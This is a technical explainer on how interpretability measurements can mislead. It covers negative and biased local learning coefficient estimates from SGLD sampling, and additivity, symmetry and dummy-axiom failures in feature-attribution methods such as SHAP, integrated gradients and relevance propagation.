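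The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t .$$

At each step, the program picks a random batch of $m$ training examples and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, $\nabla L_m$. It then moves the weights slightly against the gradient, which lowers the loss. The $\gamma$ term pulls the weights back toward $w^*$ like a spring. The last term, a fresh set of random numbers $\xi_t$ from a bell curve, pushes them in a random direction. The step size $\eta$ scales all three movements. After thousands of steps, the program discards the early part of the run, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts $L_n(w^*)$ and multiplies by $n\beta$.

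### How an estimate becomes negative

Since $n\beta$ is positive, the estimate is negative exactly when the sampled settings have a lower average loss than $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda < 0 \iff \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_n(w_t) < L_n(w^*).$$

A negative estimate means either that the sampler found settings with lower loss than $w^*$ or that the program measured a loss inaccurately. If $w^*$ had the lowest loss of all the settings the sampler visited, and the program measured every loss accurately, no sampled loss would be below $L_n(w^*)$, and neither would their average. So random movement of the sampler can't make the estimate negative by itself, whereas many other estimators return negative values for a small positive quantity just because their results scatter around it.

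One possible cause is that $w^*$ isn't a local minimum, because training stopped too early or kept bouncing around above the bottom of the basin. If the loss at $w^*$ is $\delta$ above the minimum, the estimate is too low by about $n\beta\delta$. With 50,000 training examples, $n\beta$ is about 4,600, so a gap of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 4.6.

Estimates can also be negative when $w^*$ is a true local minimum, because the sampler can start there and still move to an area with lower loss, as Lau and colleagues point out. In that case, the sampler settings are at fault. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) takes negative estimates to mean that $w^*$ isn't a minimum, but that doesn't follow if the sampler may have moved away from one.

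Finite data can also lower the estimate. The theory requires $w^*$ to minimise the loss on the whole population of possible examples, but the program uses the loss on $n$ of them, which has its minimum somewhere slightly different. In a well-specified model with $d$ parameters and no redundancies, this changes the estimate from $d/2$ to about

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{d}{2} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2_d ,$$

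where $\chi^2_d$ is a random quantity that averages $d$. With 1,000 examples, the estimate is therefore about 14% too low on average. It is negative only if $\chi^2_d$ exceeds $6.9\,d$, which has a probability below 1% for one parameter and is practically impossible for ten.

Errors in measuring the loss can be more serious because the program multiplies them by $n\beta$. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.0001 in the baseline loss $L_n(w^*)$ moves the estimate by about 7. Lau and colleagues compute this baseline on the whole dataset. Computing it on a single batch is faster but adds noise, which is also multiplied by $n\beta$.

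If the loss can't be below zero, as with squared error, then neither can the average sampled loss, and so

$$\hat\lambda \ge -\,n\beta L_n(w^*).$$

Finding lower-loss settings can therefore reduce the estimate by at most $n\beta L_n(w^*)$. This bound is useful to compute before interpreting an LLC, since it applies to both a missed minimum and an escape. Early in training, when the loss is high, the bound is usually too large to rule out a serious error.

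### Negative values in a toy model

The clearest documented case is Chen and colleagues' experiment on the toy model of superposition, a small network that must compress several features into fewer dimensions. Their main version has six features and two hidden units, so each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane. Training tends to stall where the arrows form a regular polygon. These settings are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero.

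They ran training 400 times and estimated the LLC along the way. They used the same sampler settings throughout, with a step size of 0.001 and 500 steps, because they couldn't predict which critical points a run would visit. The estimates for the most degenerate points, those with the most redundant directions, were negative. Plots of the loss during sampling showed that this happened because, with a badly chosen step size, the sampler could drop out of the region it was supposed to measure and into one with lower loss.

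Chen and colleagues noted that the estimates still ranked the points correctly, with lower values for more degenerate points. The escapes may partly explain the correct ranking. In this model, more degenerate points generally have higher loss, so the loss drops further when the sampler escapes from one, which lowers the estimate.

Smaller steps reduced the problem but required more of them. For a second set of estimates, the researchers chose step sizes by hand for each group of critical points with similar loss, from 0.0000005 to 0.00005, and ran 10,000 steps instead of 500. They ran ten chains (independent sampling runs) at each critical point, and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of samples had a lower loss than the critical point. For three points they could also calculate the exact LLC:

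| Critical point | Exact LLC | Estimate (standard deviation across chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias on the sixth feature | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

The estimates are close to the exact values, but all three are too high. Discarding chains because their losses are low may contribute to this, just as deleting negative estimates raises the average.

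The filter can also miss an escape. Suppose a chain starts at the plain pentagon but spends all its time around the version with a positive bias, a transition that Chen and colleagues observed in training. That version has a loss of 0.0618, against 0.0687 for the plain pentagon. With the 5,000 examples used for these estimates, $n\beta$ is about 587, so the lower loss subtracts about 4.1 from that version's own LLC of 8.5, giving an estimate of 4.4. This is positive but well below the correct value of 7. According to the same theory, only about 4% of the samples would have a lower loss than the plain pentagon, so the chain would pass the 5% filter.

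### A saddle with a normal-looking estimate

At a saddle, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The program will still return a number there, but the LLC isn't defined, because the region within tolerance includes settings with much lower loss and its volume doesn't shrink to zero.

Suppose the loss near $w^*$ is quadratic, so that moving a distance $x$ in one direction changes it by $\tfrac12 h x^2$. The curvature $h$ is positive if the loss rises and negative if it falls. The sampler's distribution in that direction is a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$. The average change in loss is half of $h$ times this variance, so the direction adds

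$$\frac{n\beta h}{2(n\beta h + \gamma)}$$

to the estimate. If $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$, this is close to one half, as it should be for a well-curved direction. A flat direction adds nothing.

Take a network with ten directions and set $\gamma = 1$. Nine are well curved and together add about 4.5. In the tenth, the loss falls:

| $n\beta h$ in the tenth direction | Its contribution | Total estimate |
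|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat, not a saddle) | 0 | 4.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| −0.8 | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| −0.9 | −4.5 | 0.0 |
| −0.95 | −9.5 | −5.0 |
| −1 or below | no finite value | the sampler runs away |

An estimate of 4.0 is within the permitted range of 0 to 5, so it looks normal even though $w^*$ is not a minimum. A saddle gives a positive estimate when $n\beta h$ is between −0.9 and 0, and a negative one only when it is between −1 and −0.9.

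The range of $n\beta h$ that gives a negative total narrows as networks grow. With $k$ well-curved directions and one falling direction, the total is negative only if $n\beta h$ is below $-k/(k+1)$. With 1,000 well-curved directions, $n\beta h$ would have to be between −1 and −0.999. The contributions of several falling directions can add up, but a positive total in a large network is still very weak evidence that the weights are at a minimum.

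Changing $\gamma$ is more informative. At a true minimum in this quadratic model, reducing $\gamma$ can only raise the estimate, because the samples spread further up the sides of the basin. At the saddle with $n\beta h = -0.5$, reducing $\gamma$ lowers the total estimate from 4.0 at $\gamma = 1$ to 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.6$ and −0.5 at $\gamma = 0.55$.

Researchers who get a negative estimate may increase $\gamma$, because a stronger spring keeps the sampler from escaping, but too strong a spring makes the estimate too low. Suppose all ten directions curve upwards with $n\beta h = 100$, so the correct LLC is 5. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimate is 4.95. With $\gamma = 100$ it falls to 2.5, and with $\gamma = 10{,}000$ to 0.05. The last value is positive but far too small, because the spring holds the samples so close to $w^*$ that the shape of the loss barely affects them. Lau and colleagues warn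 about this and recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, with smaller steps and longer runs if the sampler escapes.

### A setting that removed the warning

Barajas-Solano estimated the LLC of a small network that solves an equation for heat flow. The loss is a squared error that measures how far the network's solution is from satisfying the equation. The estimator divides this error by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is a noise level that the researcher chooses. Estimates were often negative with $\sigma = 0.01$, so Barajas-Solano rejected that value and used $\sigma = 1$. The estimates then settled at about 9.5 for every learning rate, batch size and random seed, even though the trained weights were very different.

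Increasing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 1 divides the loss and all its curvatures by 10,000. A falling direction with $n\beta h = -0.5$ would then have $n\beta h = -0.00005$ and contribute almost nothing to the total. The estimator used 256 points, so $n\beta$ is about 46, and one trained network had a squared error of 0.0000185. The estimate for that network cannot go below $-n\beta L_n(w^*)$, which is about −4.3 with $\sigma = 0.01$ but only −0.0004 with $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 1$, the estimate therefore could not be noticeably negative, whether or not the weights were at a minimum.

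The estimate of 9.5 also implies that the sampler moved far from the trained solution. By the formula, the sampled weights had an average squared error of about 0.41, over 20,000 times that of the trained network. The estimate therefore describes the landscape at a very coarse scale, whereas the LLC is defined by what happens as the tolerance approaches zero. This could also explain why such different trained weights gave the same number. The paper does warn that estimates from early in training may be small or negative because the weights aren't yet at a minimum.

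### Influence functions and damping

Influence functions have a similar weakness. They estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. For the example's own loss, the predicted effect is proportional to

$$-\,g^\top H^{-1} g ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of that example's loss and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures of the total loss. The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum where every curvature is positive. The result must then be negative, because giving an example more weight makes the network fit it better. A positive value is impossible.

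Large networks have many curvatures near or below zero, which makes $H^{-1}$ unstable or meaningless. A common solution is damping, which adds a constant $\delta$ to every curvature. In a direction with curvature −0.5, the undamped formula gives $-g^2/(-0.5) = +2g^2$, an impossible value that shows the weights are not at a minimum. With $\delta = 1$, it gives $-g^2/0.5 = -2g^2$, which has the expected sign. Damping can be a reasonable way to stabilise a calculation, but here, like a strong spring in the LLC sampler, it removes the warning without bringing the weights to a minimum.

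### Checks on the sampler

The loss trace, a plot of the loss at each sampling step, is the simplest check. It starts at $L_n(w^*)$ and normally rises until the samples have fully spread out. Averaging before it levels off gives an estimate that is too low. Lau and colleagues advise waiting until the trace is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. Researchers often judge this by eye. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for example, used traces to choose eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

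Step size needs a separate check. In the quadratic example, write $A = n\beta h + \gamma$. SGLD's finite steps inflate each direction's contribution by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \eta A/4}.$$

At $\eta A = 2$, the contribution doubles, and at $\eta A = 4$ the sampler diverges. Ten well-curved directions would give an estimate of about 10 at $\eta A = 2$, twice the limit of $d/2$. But most networks have an LLC far below $d/2$, so their estimates could double without coming near that limit. Tighter limits would catch more errors. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives such limits for small networks, including at points where an earlier formula doesn't apply.

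Lau and colleagues detect steps that are too large by borrowing a calculation from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes similar steps but accepts or rejects each one to correct for numerical error. When the steps are accurate, it accepts nearly all of them. Lau and colleagues compute the acceptance probability without rejecting any steps, and recommend keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95.

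Their 2023 preprint reverses the adjustment, recommending a larger step size when acceptance is below the range and a smaller one when it is above. Low acceptance indicates large numerical errors, and larger steps would make them worse, as the same appendix explains a few lines earlier. The step size should go down when acceptance is below 0.9 and can go up when it is above 0.95, to save computing time.

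A flat trace and a high acceptance probability show that the sampler has settled and is following its intended distribution, but not that this distribution is centred on a minimum. In the saddle example with $n\beta h = -0.5$, the distribution is an ordinary bell curve, so a long run with small steps would pass both checks and return 4.0.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with full MALA on a small network with two hidden layers, using between 100 and 100,000 training examples. The estimates agreed, and SGLD was much faster. This is good evidence that SGLD's shortcuts did little harm in that network. But if sampling had started at a saddle point, both methods could have produced the same meaningless number.

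### Networks with known answers

Comparing estimates with exact values tests the whole procedure, but exact values are rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the learning coefficient for any polynomial in two parameters, and notes that without known values it can be hard to tell whether an SGLD run has converged.

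For large models, the main test case is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another with no other operations. It computes the same functions as a single matrix, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so many changes to its weights leave the loss unchanged. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of this kind with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the formula. They had to tune the sampler separately for each size, and some runs still diverged.

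Lau and colleagues compared the formula's value, which is the lowest LLC among all the best weight settings of a network, with the LLC they measured at one randomly chosen setting. They expected the difference to be small but didn't know. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing settings whose own LLC they could compute exactly. Some were special settings that attain the minimum, in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical, and for those the calculation was feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters.

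Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers. Each was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. The direction of the errors also depended on where the sampler started. SGLD's estimates were too low at the special settings and accurate at typical ones. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight gave estimates that were too high at typical settings, which they could not explain. A sampler calibrated at one kind of minimum can therefore be biased at another, even within the same type of network.

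They recommend RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, one of the adaptive samplers, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size was too large, it returned values orders of magnitude above $d/2$. In a small language model, where the correct LLC was unknown, it returned "not a number" errors, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious warning. A user who can't check the answer may be better off with a sampler whose failures are obvious than with one that is slightly more accurate on average.

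Success on deep linear networks is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual mathematical guarantees for SGLD don't apply to these networks once they have more than one layer, because the loss rises too steeply far from the minimum. So far, only experiments show that SGLD works on them. Hitchcock and Hoogland also point out that deep linear networks lack some kinds of redundancy that other models can have.

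### Removing negative estimates by hand

Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of ResNet18, an image classifier, while training it on small photographs. They found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries each training step over into the next) all led to lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. To keep the estimates comparable, they used the same sampler settings throughout each set of experiments. These settings didn't suit every network, so some estimates were negative or diverged.

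They removed these cases by hand. They say the cases were rare, so removing them left the curves unchanged and only widened the error bars, since fewer repetitions remained. This is plausible, and they deserve credit for reporting the removals. But they don't say how many cases they removed or under which training conditions. Each condition had only five repetitions, so removing even one could matter.

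The failed estimates that remained are a bigger concern than the ones that were removed. Higher learning rates and smaller batches make training noisier, which tends to leave the weights higher above the bottom of a basin. That alone would lower the estimates, as in the reported result, but usually not enough to make them negative.

The limit $n\beta L_n(w^*)$ indicates how much of the result this error could explain. With 50,000 training images, a training loss of 0.0001 allows a downward error of at most about 0.5, while a loss of 0.1 allows one of about 460. Lau and colleagues report that the training loss fell to zero in most runs. In those runs, the comparison at the end of training is fairly safe from this error, but the early parts of the curves are much less safe.

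### What the coefficient tracks

Even an accurate LLC might not measure what people want to know. Researchers have used it to detect when a network acquires a new ability, and sometimes describe a low LLC as a sign that the network has found a simple solution. Lau and colleagues give a counterexample to the broader reading. Their model has one weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and blends two functions:

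$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x).$$

Let $f_1$ return its input unchanged, and let $f_2$ be a huge table of random values. The LLC is 1/2 if the correct answer is $f_1$ but only 1/16 if it is $f_2$, because in the second case the loss hardly changes as $w$ moves away from 0. The random table has the lower LLC even though any ordinary description of it would be far longer. The LLC measures how precisely this model must set its weights, not how complicated the resulting function is. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and think the two kinds of complexity may be more closely related in real networks, but they leave the question open.

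The best recent evidence that the LLC tracks something useful concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to give correct answers on new ones. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives exact formulas for the LLC of small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime and whose hidden units square their inputs. At a typical solution, each hidden unit adds $(d + p - 1)/2$ to the LLC, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $p$ the number of outputs, until the total reaches a ceiling. Under further conditions, a solution that needs fewer distinct hidden units has a proportionally lower LLC. With 14 inputs and 7 outputs, the LLC is 100 for ten such units and 40 for four.

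They explain grokking as the network's move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. They report that LLC estimates made from the training data alone track the start of generalisation. This is useful because the training loss is already close to zero while the network is still memorising, so it can't reveal the change.

In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC rises in steps as the loss falls. The two findings are compatible. In the theory, a solution's score is approximately $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$, with lower scores preferred, so a lower loss can make up for greater complexity. When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower LLC is preferred.

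The rising pattern is harder to interpret because a faulty measurement could also produce it. When the loss is high, the sampler can find nearby settings with lower loss, which pulls the estimate down. As the loss falls during training, this error shrinks and the estimate rises, whatever the network is learning. Chen and colleagues can partly rule this out with their exact values for three critical points. Researchers who plot the LLC of a large language model during training have no exact values, so they need to compare the curve with one from a similar training run in which the ability never appears.

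## Feature attributions that break their own axioms

Exact values for the LLC are known only for a few special networks. Feature attributions are easier to check, because their sum can be compared with the model's output. If the sum differs from the output, the calculation contains an error. Individual attributions can still be wrong when the sum matches, and even correct ones may not answer the user's question.

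### The axioms

Researchers justify attribution methods by axioms, rules that a reasonable division of the output should obey. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write additivity, which they call completeness, as

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input in question, and $X$ is a baseline input. The baseline can be a single input or a random draw from the training data.

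Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that have the same values and play interchangeable roles. If $f = x_1 + x_2$ and both features rise from 0 to 3, each must get 3.

Under the dummy axiom, a feature that the model doesn't use gets an attribution of zero. SHAP's documentation illustrates this with a decision tree that has four inputs but splits on only one of them. That input gets 0.5 and the others get 0.

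Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same attributions for any two programs that return the same output for every input, such as one that computes $2x$ and one that computes $x + x$.

Linearity applies to models that add up separate functions of single features, such as $f = x_1^2 + 3x_2$. It requires $x_2$ to have the same attribution as it would if $3x_2$ were the whole model.

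### Shapley values and integrated gradients

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should share what they earn together. His answer starts from a function $v(S)$, which gives the worth of every possible subgroup $S$. Add the members one at a time, note how much each one raises the total on arrival, and average over all the orders in which they could arrive. For $n$ members this gives

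$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In interpretability the members are features, and $v(S)$ is usually the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary. Suppose the average output is 10 with nothing fixed, 14 with feature 1 fixed, 12 with feature 2 fixed and 20 with both fixed. Feature 1 adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 6. Feature 2 adds 2 or 6, so it gets 4. The two values add up to 10, the full rise from 10 to 20.

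Shapley proved that only this division satisfies additivity, symmetry, dummy and linearity. But his axioms apply to $v$, not the model. *Feature Importance* (2023) states his dummy axiom as a condition on $v$: a feature gets zero if adding it to every set $S$ leaves $v(S)$ unchanged. Different ways of averaging over the missing features give a different $v$, and so different Shapley values for the same model.

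Integrated gradients instead moves the input along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the effect of each feature on the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Additivity holds along any path, straight or not, because the small changes along the path sum to the total change. If both features of $f = x_1x_2$ rise from 0 to 1 along a straight line, each gets an attribution of 0.5. If $x_1$ rises first and $x_2$ afterwards, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both pairs of attributions sum to 1, but the second breaks symmetry.

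*Feature Importance* questions whether importance should be additive when features interact. In this example, neither feature has any effect while the other is 0, so assigning half the importance to each is a convention rather than a fact about the model.

### A gap that measures numerical error

A small function shows what a failed sum can reveal. Let

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the output rises by 1, and the only feature must get an attribution of 1.

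A simple method multiplies the gradient at the input by the input. The function is flat at $x = 2$, so this gives $0 \times 2 = 0$. The result leaves out the function's whole rise because the method uses only the slope at the end of the path.

The exact integrated gradient is 1. Software usually can't compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient over sample points. With five steps and the gradient taken at the right-hand end of each, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 0.8. With 101 steps, the same calculation gives 0.990.

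The gap of 0.2 is entirely numerical error, and the user can detect it without knowing the correct attribution. Using more steps shrinks the gap, and if it didn't, that would point to a bug.

With several features, the errors can cancel. Suppose the model is $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ and both inputs are 2. The correct attributions are 1 and −1, but five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Each is wrong by 20%, yet they still add up to the correct total of 0.

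The sum also can't reveal a badly chosen baseline. If the path in the one-feature example starts at 1 instead of 0, the output doesn't change along it and the attribution is 0, which satisfies additivity just as the attribution of 1 did.

### The additivity check in SHAP

SHAP, a widely used library for computing Shapley values, includes an additivity check in its explainer for models made of decision trees. According to SHAP's documentation, the check adds the attributions to the expected value, which is the model's average output, and compares the total with the model's output for the input being explained. The check takes little time and is on by default, but users can turn it off with a single setting.

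The check runs only when the explainer divides up the model's margin, the raw score before any conversion to a probability. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, the margin is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. SHAP can also divide up the probability or the model's loss, but without this check.

Correct attributions can look wrong when they explain a model's margin (its log-odds) but a user compares them with its probability. Suppose the expected value is −1 and the attributions are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3. Together they sum to 1, which is the correct log-odds. The model's probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so a user who compares the sum with the probability will find a gap of 0.27 even though the attributions are correct.

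A check that runs by default is valuable because many users have no other way to check an explanation. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, about 71% of whom had used feature attribution. In this small sample, 44% said one of their difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were.

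The check can fail because the attributions are wrong or because the check itself is faulty. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list fixes for both problems. Version 0.47.1, from March 2025, corrected wrong attributions for missing data in tree models built with newer versions of the scikit-learn library. It also fixed an additivity failure caused by integer overflow, in which a whole number becomes too large for 32 bits and wraps round to a small one. A third fix addressed overly tight tolerances, which can make a check reject correct attributions.

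Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, fixed two bugs in the explainer's GPU code. The code sometimes sent missing values down a different branch than the original model did, and its totals for multiclass models could be off by a constant. A constant offset breaks additivity, but the attributions may be unaffected if the error is only in the starting value they are added to.

The quickest way to remove the error message is to turn off the check. Developers of one project that depends on SHAP did this in some of their tests after hitting the error, and noted that doing so might produce inaccurate values. This is defensible as a stopgap in a test suite. In an analysis that other people will rely on, it has the same drawback as damping an influence function, because it removes the warning without correcting any error.

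A tool could also force the sum to be right by rescaling the attributions or assigning the remainder to the last feature. Additivity would then always hold, so checking it would reveal nothing.

### Correct sums with unequal shares

An attribution method can satisfy additivity exactly and still violate symmetry and implementation invariance. Suppose a model computes $50A + 50B$, where A and B are each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Its 1,000 training rows are also symmetric in A and B: 400 have neither feature, 400 have both, 100 have only A and 100 have only B. For an input with both features, the output is 50 above the average, so each feature should get an attribution of 25.

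One can write this model as a decision tree that splits on A first or as one that splits on B first, and both trees return identical outputs. SHAP's tree explainer gives 32.5 to the feature that the tree splits on first and 17.5 to the other. SHAP's exact method gives 25 to each feature for both trees.

The discrepancy comes from how the tree explainer handles missing features. If the user supplies no background data, SHAP weights the branches of the tree by the number of training rows that went down each. In the tree that starts with A, suppose A is known and B is not. The explainer follows the branch where A is present. Of the 500 training rows in that branch, 400 also have B, so the explainer returns $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 50 = 90$. If B is known and A is not, the explainer splits the weight equally between the two branches at the first step, before it uses B, and returns $0.5 \times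 100 + 0.5 \times 50 = 75$.

| Known features | Tree explainer, A split first | Missing feature drawn from all rows | Missing feature drawn from matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Attribution of A** | **32.5** | **25** | **25** |
| **Attribution of B** | **17.5** | **25** | **25** |

An explainer can consistently fill in a missing feature either by drawing from all the rows, ignoring the known feature, or by drawing only from rows that match the known feature. Either method gives A and B 25 each. The tree explainer in effect uses one method for A and the other for B, depending on which feature comes first in the tree. Shapley's formula then divides these uneven values correctly, and the attributions sum to 50 in every column.

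The library also offers a faster approximation that uses only one order of the features. For the tree that starts with A, the output goes from 50 to 90 to 100, so A gets 40 and B gets 10. These also sum to 50.

Comparing two programs doesn't necessarily reveal the fault. FastTreeSHAP, a faster implementation of the same algorithm, returns the same unequal values. Running the explainer on two trees known to be equivalent reveals the fault, as does comparing its results with those of a method that uses only the tree's inputs and outputs.

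Equivalent trees have a single correct answer, but models retrained on the same data may not. Two training runs usually produce slightly different models, and if two features are strongly correlated, one model may rely more on the first and the other on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A complete ranking leaves no pair undecided, so it has to put one of the two features above the other. (This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with sums.) A stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, and a faithful one has to follow each model. A ranking that flips after retraining may therefore be accurate for both models and not a sign of a broken tool.

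### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method, starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. The total should stay the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)} = \dots = f(x),$$

where $R_i^{(\ell)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $\ell$. Researchers call this conservation. It is additivity applied at every step, with a baseline output of zero, and so it can show in which layer an error arises.

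In a network whose units only add, multiply by fixed weights and cut off negative values, the simplest version of the method is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and any function with this property satisfies $\sum_j x_j\,\partial f/\partial x_j = f(x)$, so conservation holds automatically.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, lack this property. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced the failure to two transformer components, layer normalisation and attention.

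Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Activations of 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. Activations of 6 and 2 also become 1 and −1. Because doubling the input doesn't change the output, the gradient times the input sums to 0, and all the relevance of the first output, which is 1, is lost. Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. The first output is then half the difference between the two activations, so their attributions are $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$, which sum to the output of 1.

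Attention has the opposite problem, because the gradient times the input counts its output twice. Attention multiplies information from other words by weights that the network also computes from the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, but the gradient times the input gives 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, for a total of 4. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weight as a constant too, which leaves 2 for the value and nothing for the weight. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives 1 to each and passes the weight's share back to the activations that determined it.

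Both rules conserve the total for this product, but they differ in whether they assign any credit to the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each word. Checking for conservation revealed the original error, but it can't show which repair is better. To compare the repairs, both groups removed parts of the input in order of relevance and measured how the output changed.

### High scores for irrelevant features

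Whether the dummy axiom guarantees zero attribution for irrelevant features depends on what "irrelevant" means and on how the tool fills in missing features.

Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two are always equal, each being 0 or 1 half the time. In the input being explained, both are 1. If the tool draws missing features from matching rows, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the average output rises from 0.5 to 1 whichever feature is revealed first. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of 0.25, even though the model never uses $x_2$. If the tool draws them from all rows instead, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.

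*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that crediting an unused feature is consistent with Shapley's own axioms, because $x_2$ does change $v$, but violates a later dummy axiom by Sundararajan and Najmi that refers to the model directly. Drawing from all rows satisfies the later axiom but runs the model on impossible inputs, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$. The paper argues that this is still a reasonable choice for studying a particular model, and that drawing only from rows that match the known feature values is reasonable for studying patterns in the data.

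A sharper dispute began when Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) found, in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, that Shapley values can give irrelevant features higher scores than relevant ones. They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed.

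Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, use a model with two features to show this. One version of it returns the following outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed and 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed. Fixing $x_1$ therefore raises the average by 0.25 if $x_1$ is fixed first and lowers it by 0.25 if $x_2$ is already fixed. These changes cancel, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0, while that of $x_2$ is 0.25. By changing the outputs in the first two rows, Létoffé and colleagues can make the score of $x_2$ as large as they like while $x_1$ stays at 0. They also construct smooth models with the same fault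 to answer the complaint that such tables are artificial.

No axiom has failed here. The attributions sum to 0.25, which is how much the output exceeds the average. Feature 2 isn't a dummy even in the stricter sense, because the model uses it whenever $x_1 = 0$. The score for $x_1$ is 0 because two effects cancel, so a user who takes it to mean "no influence" is mistaken.

Marques-Silva and Huang's leading example has four yes-or-no features. In its truth table, the output is 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise. When no features are present, the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 as absent guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 1, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.1719, larger in magnitude than the −0.1198 of each of the others.

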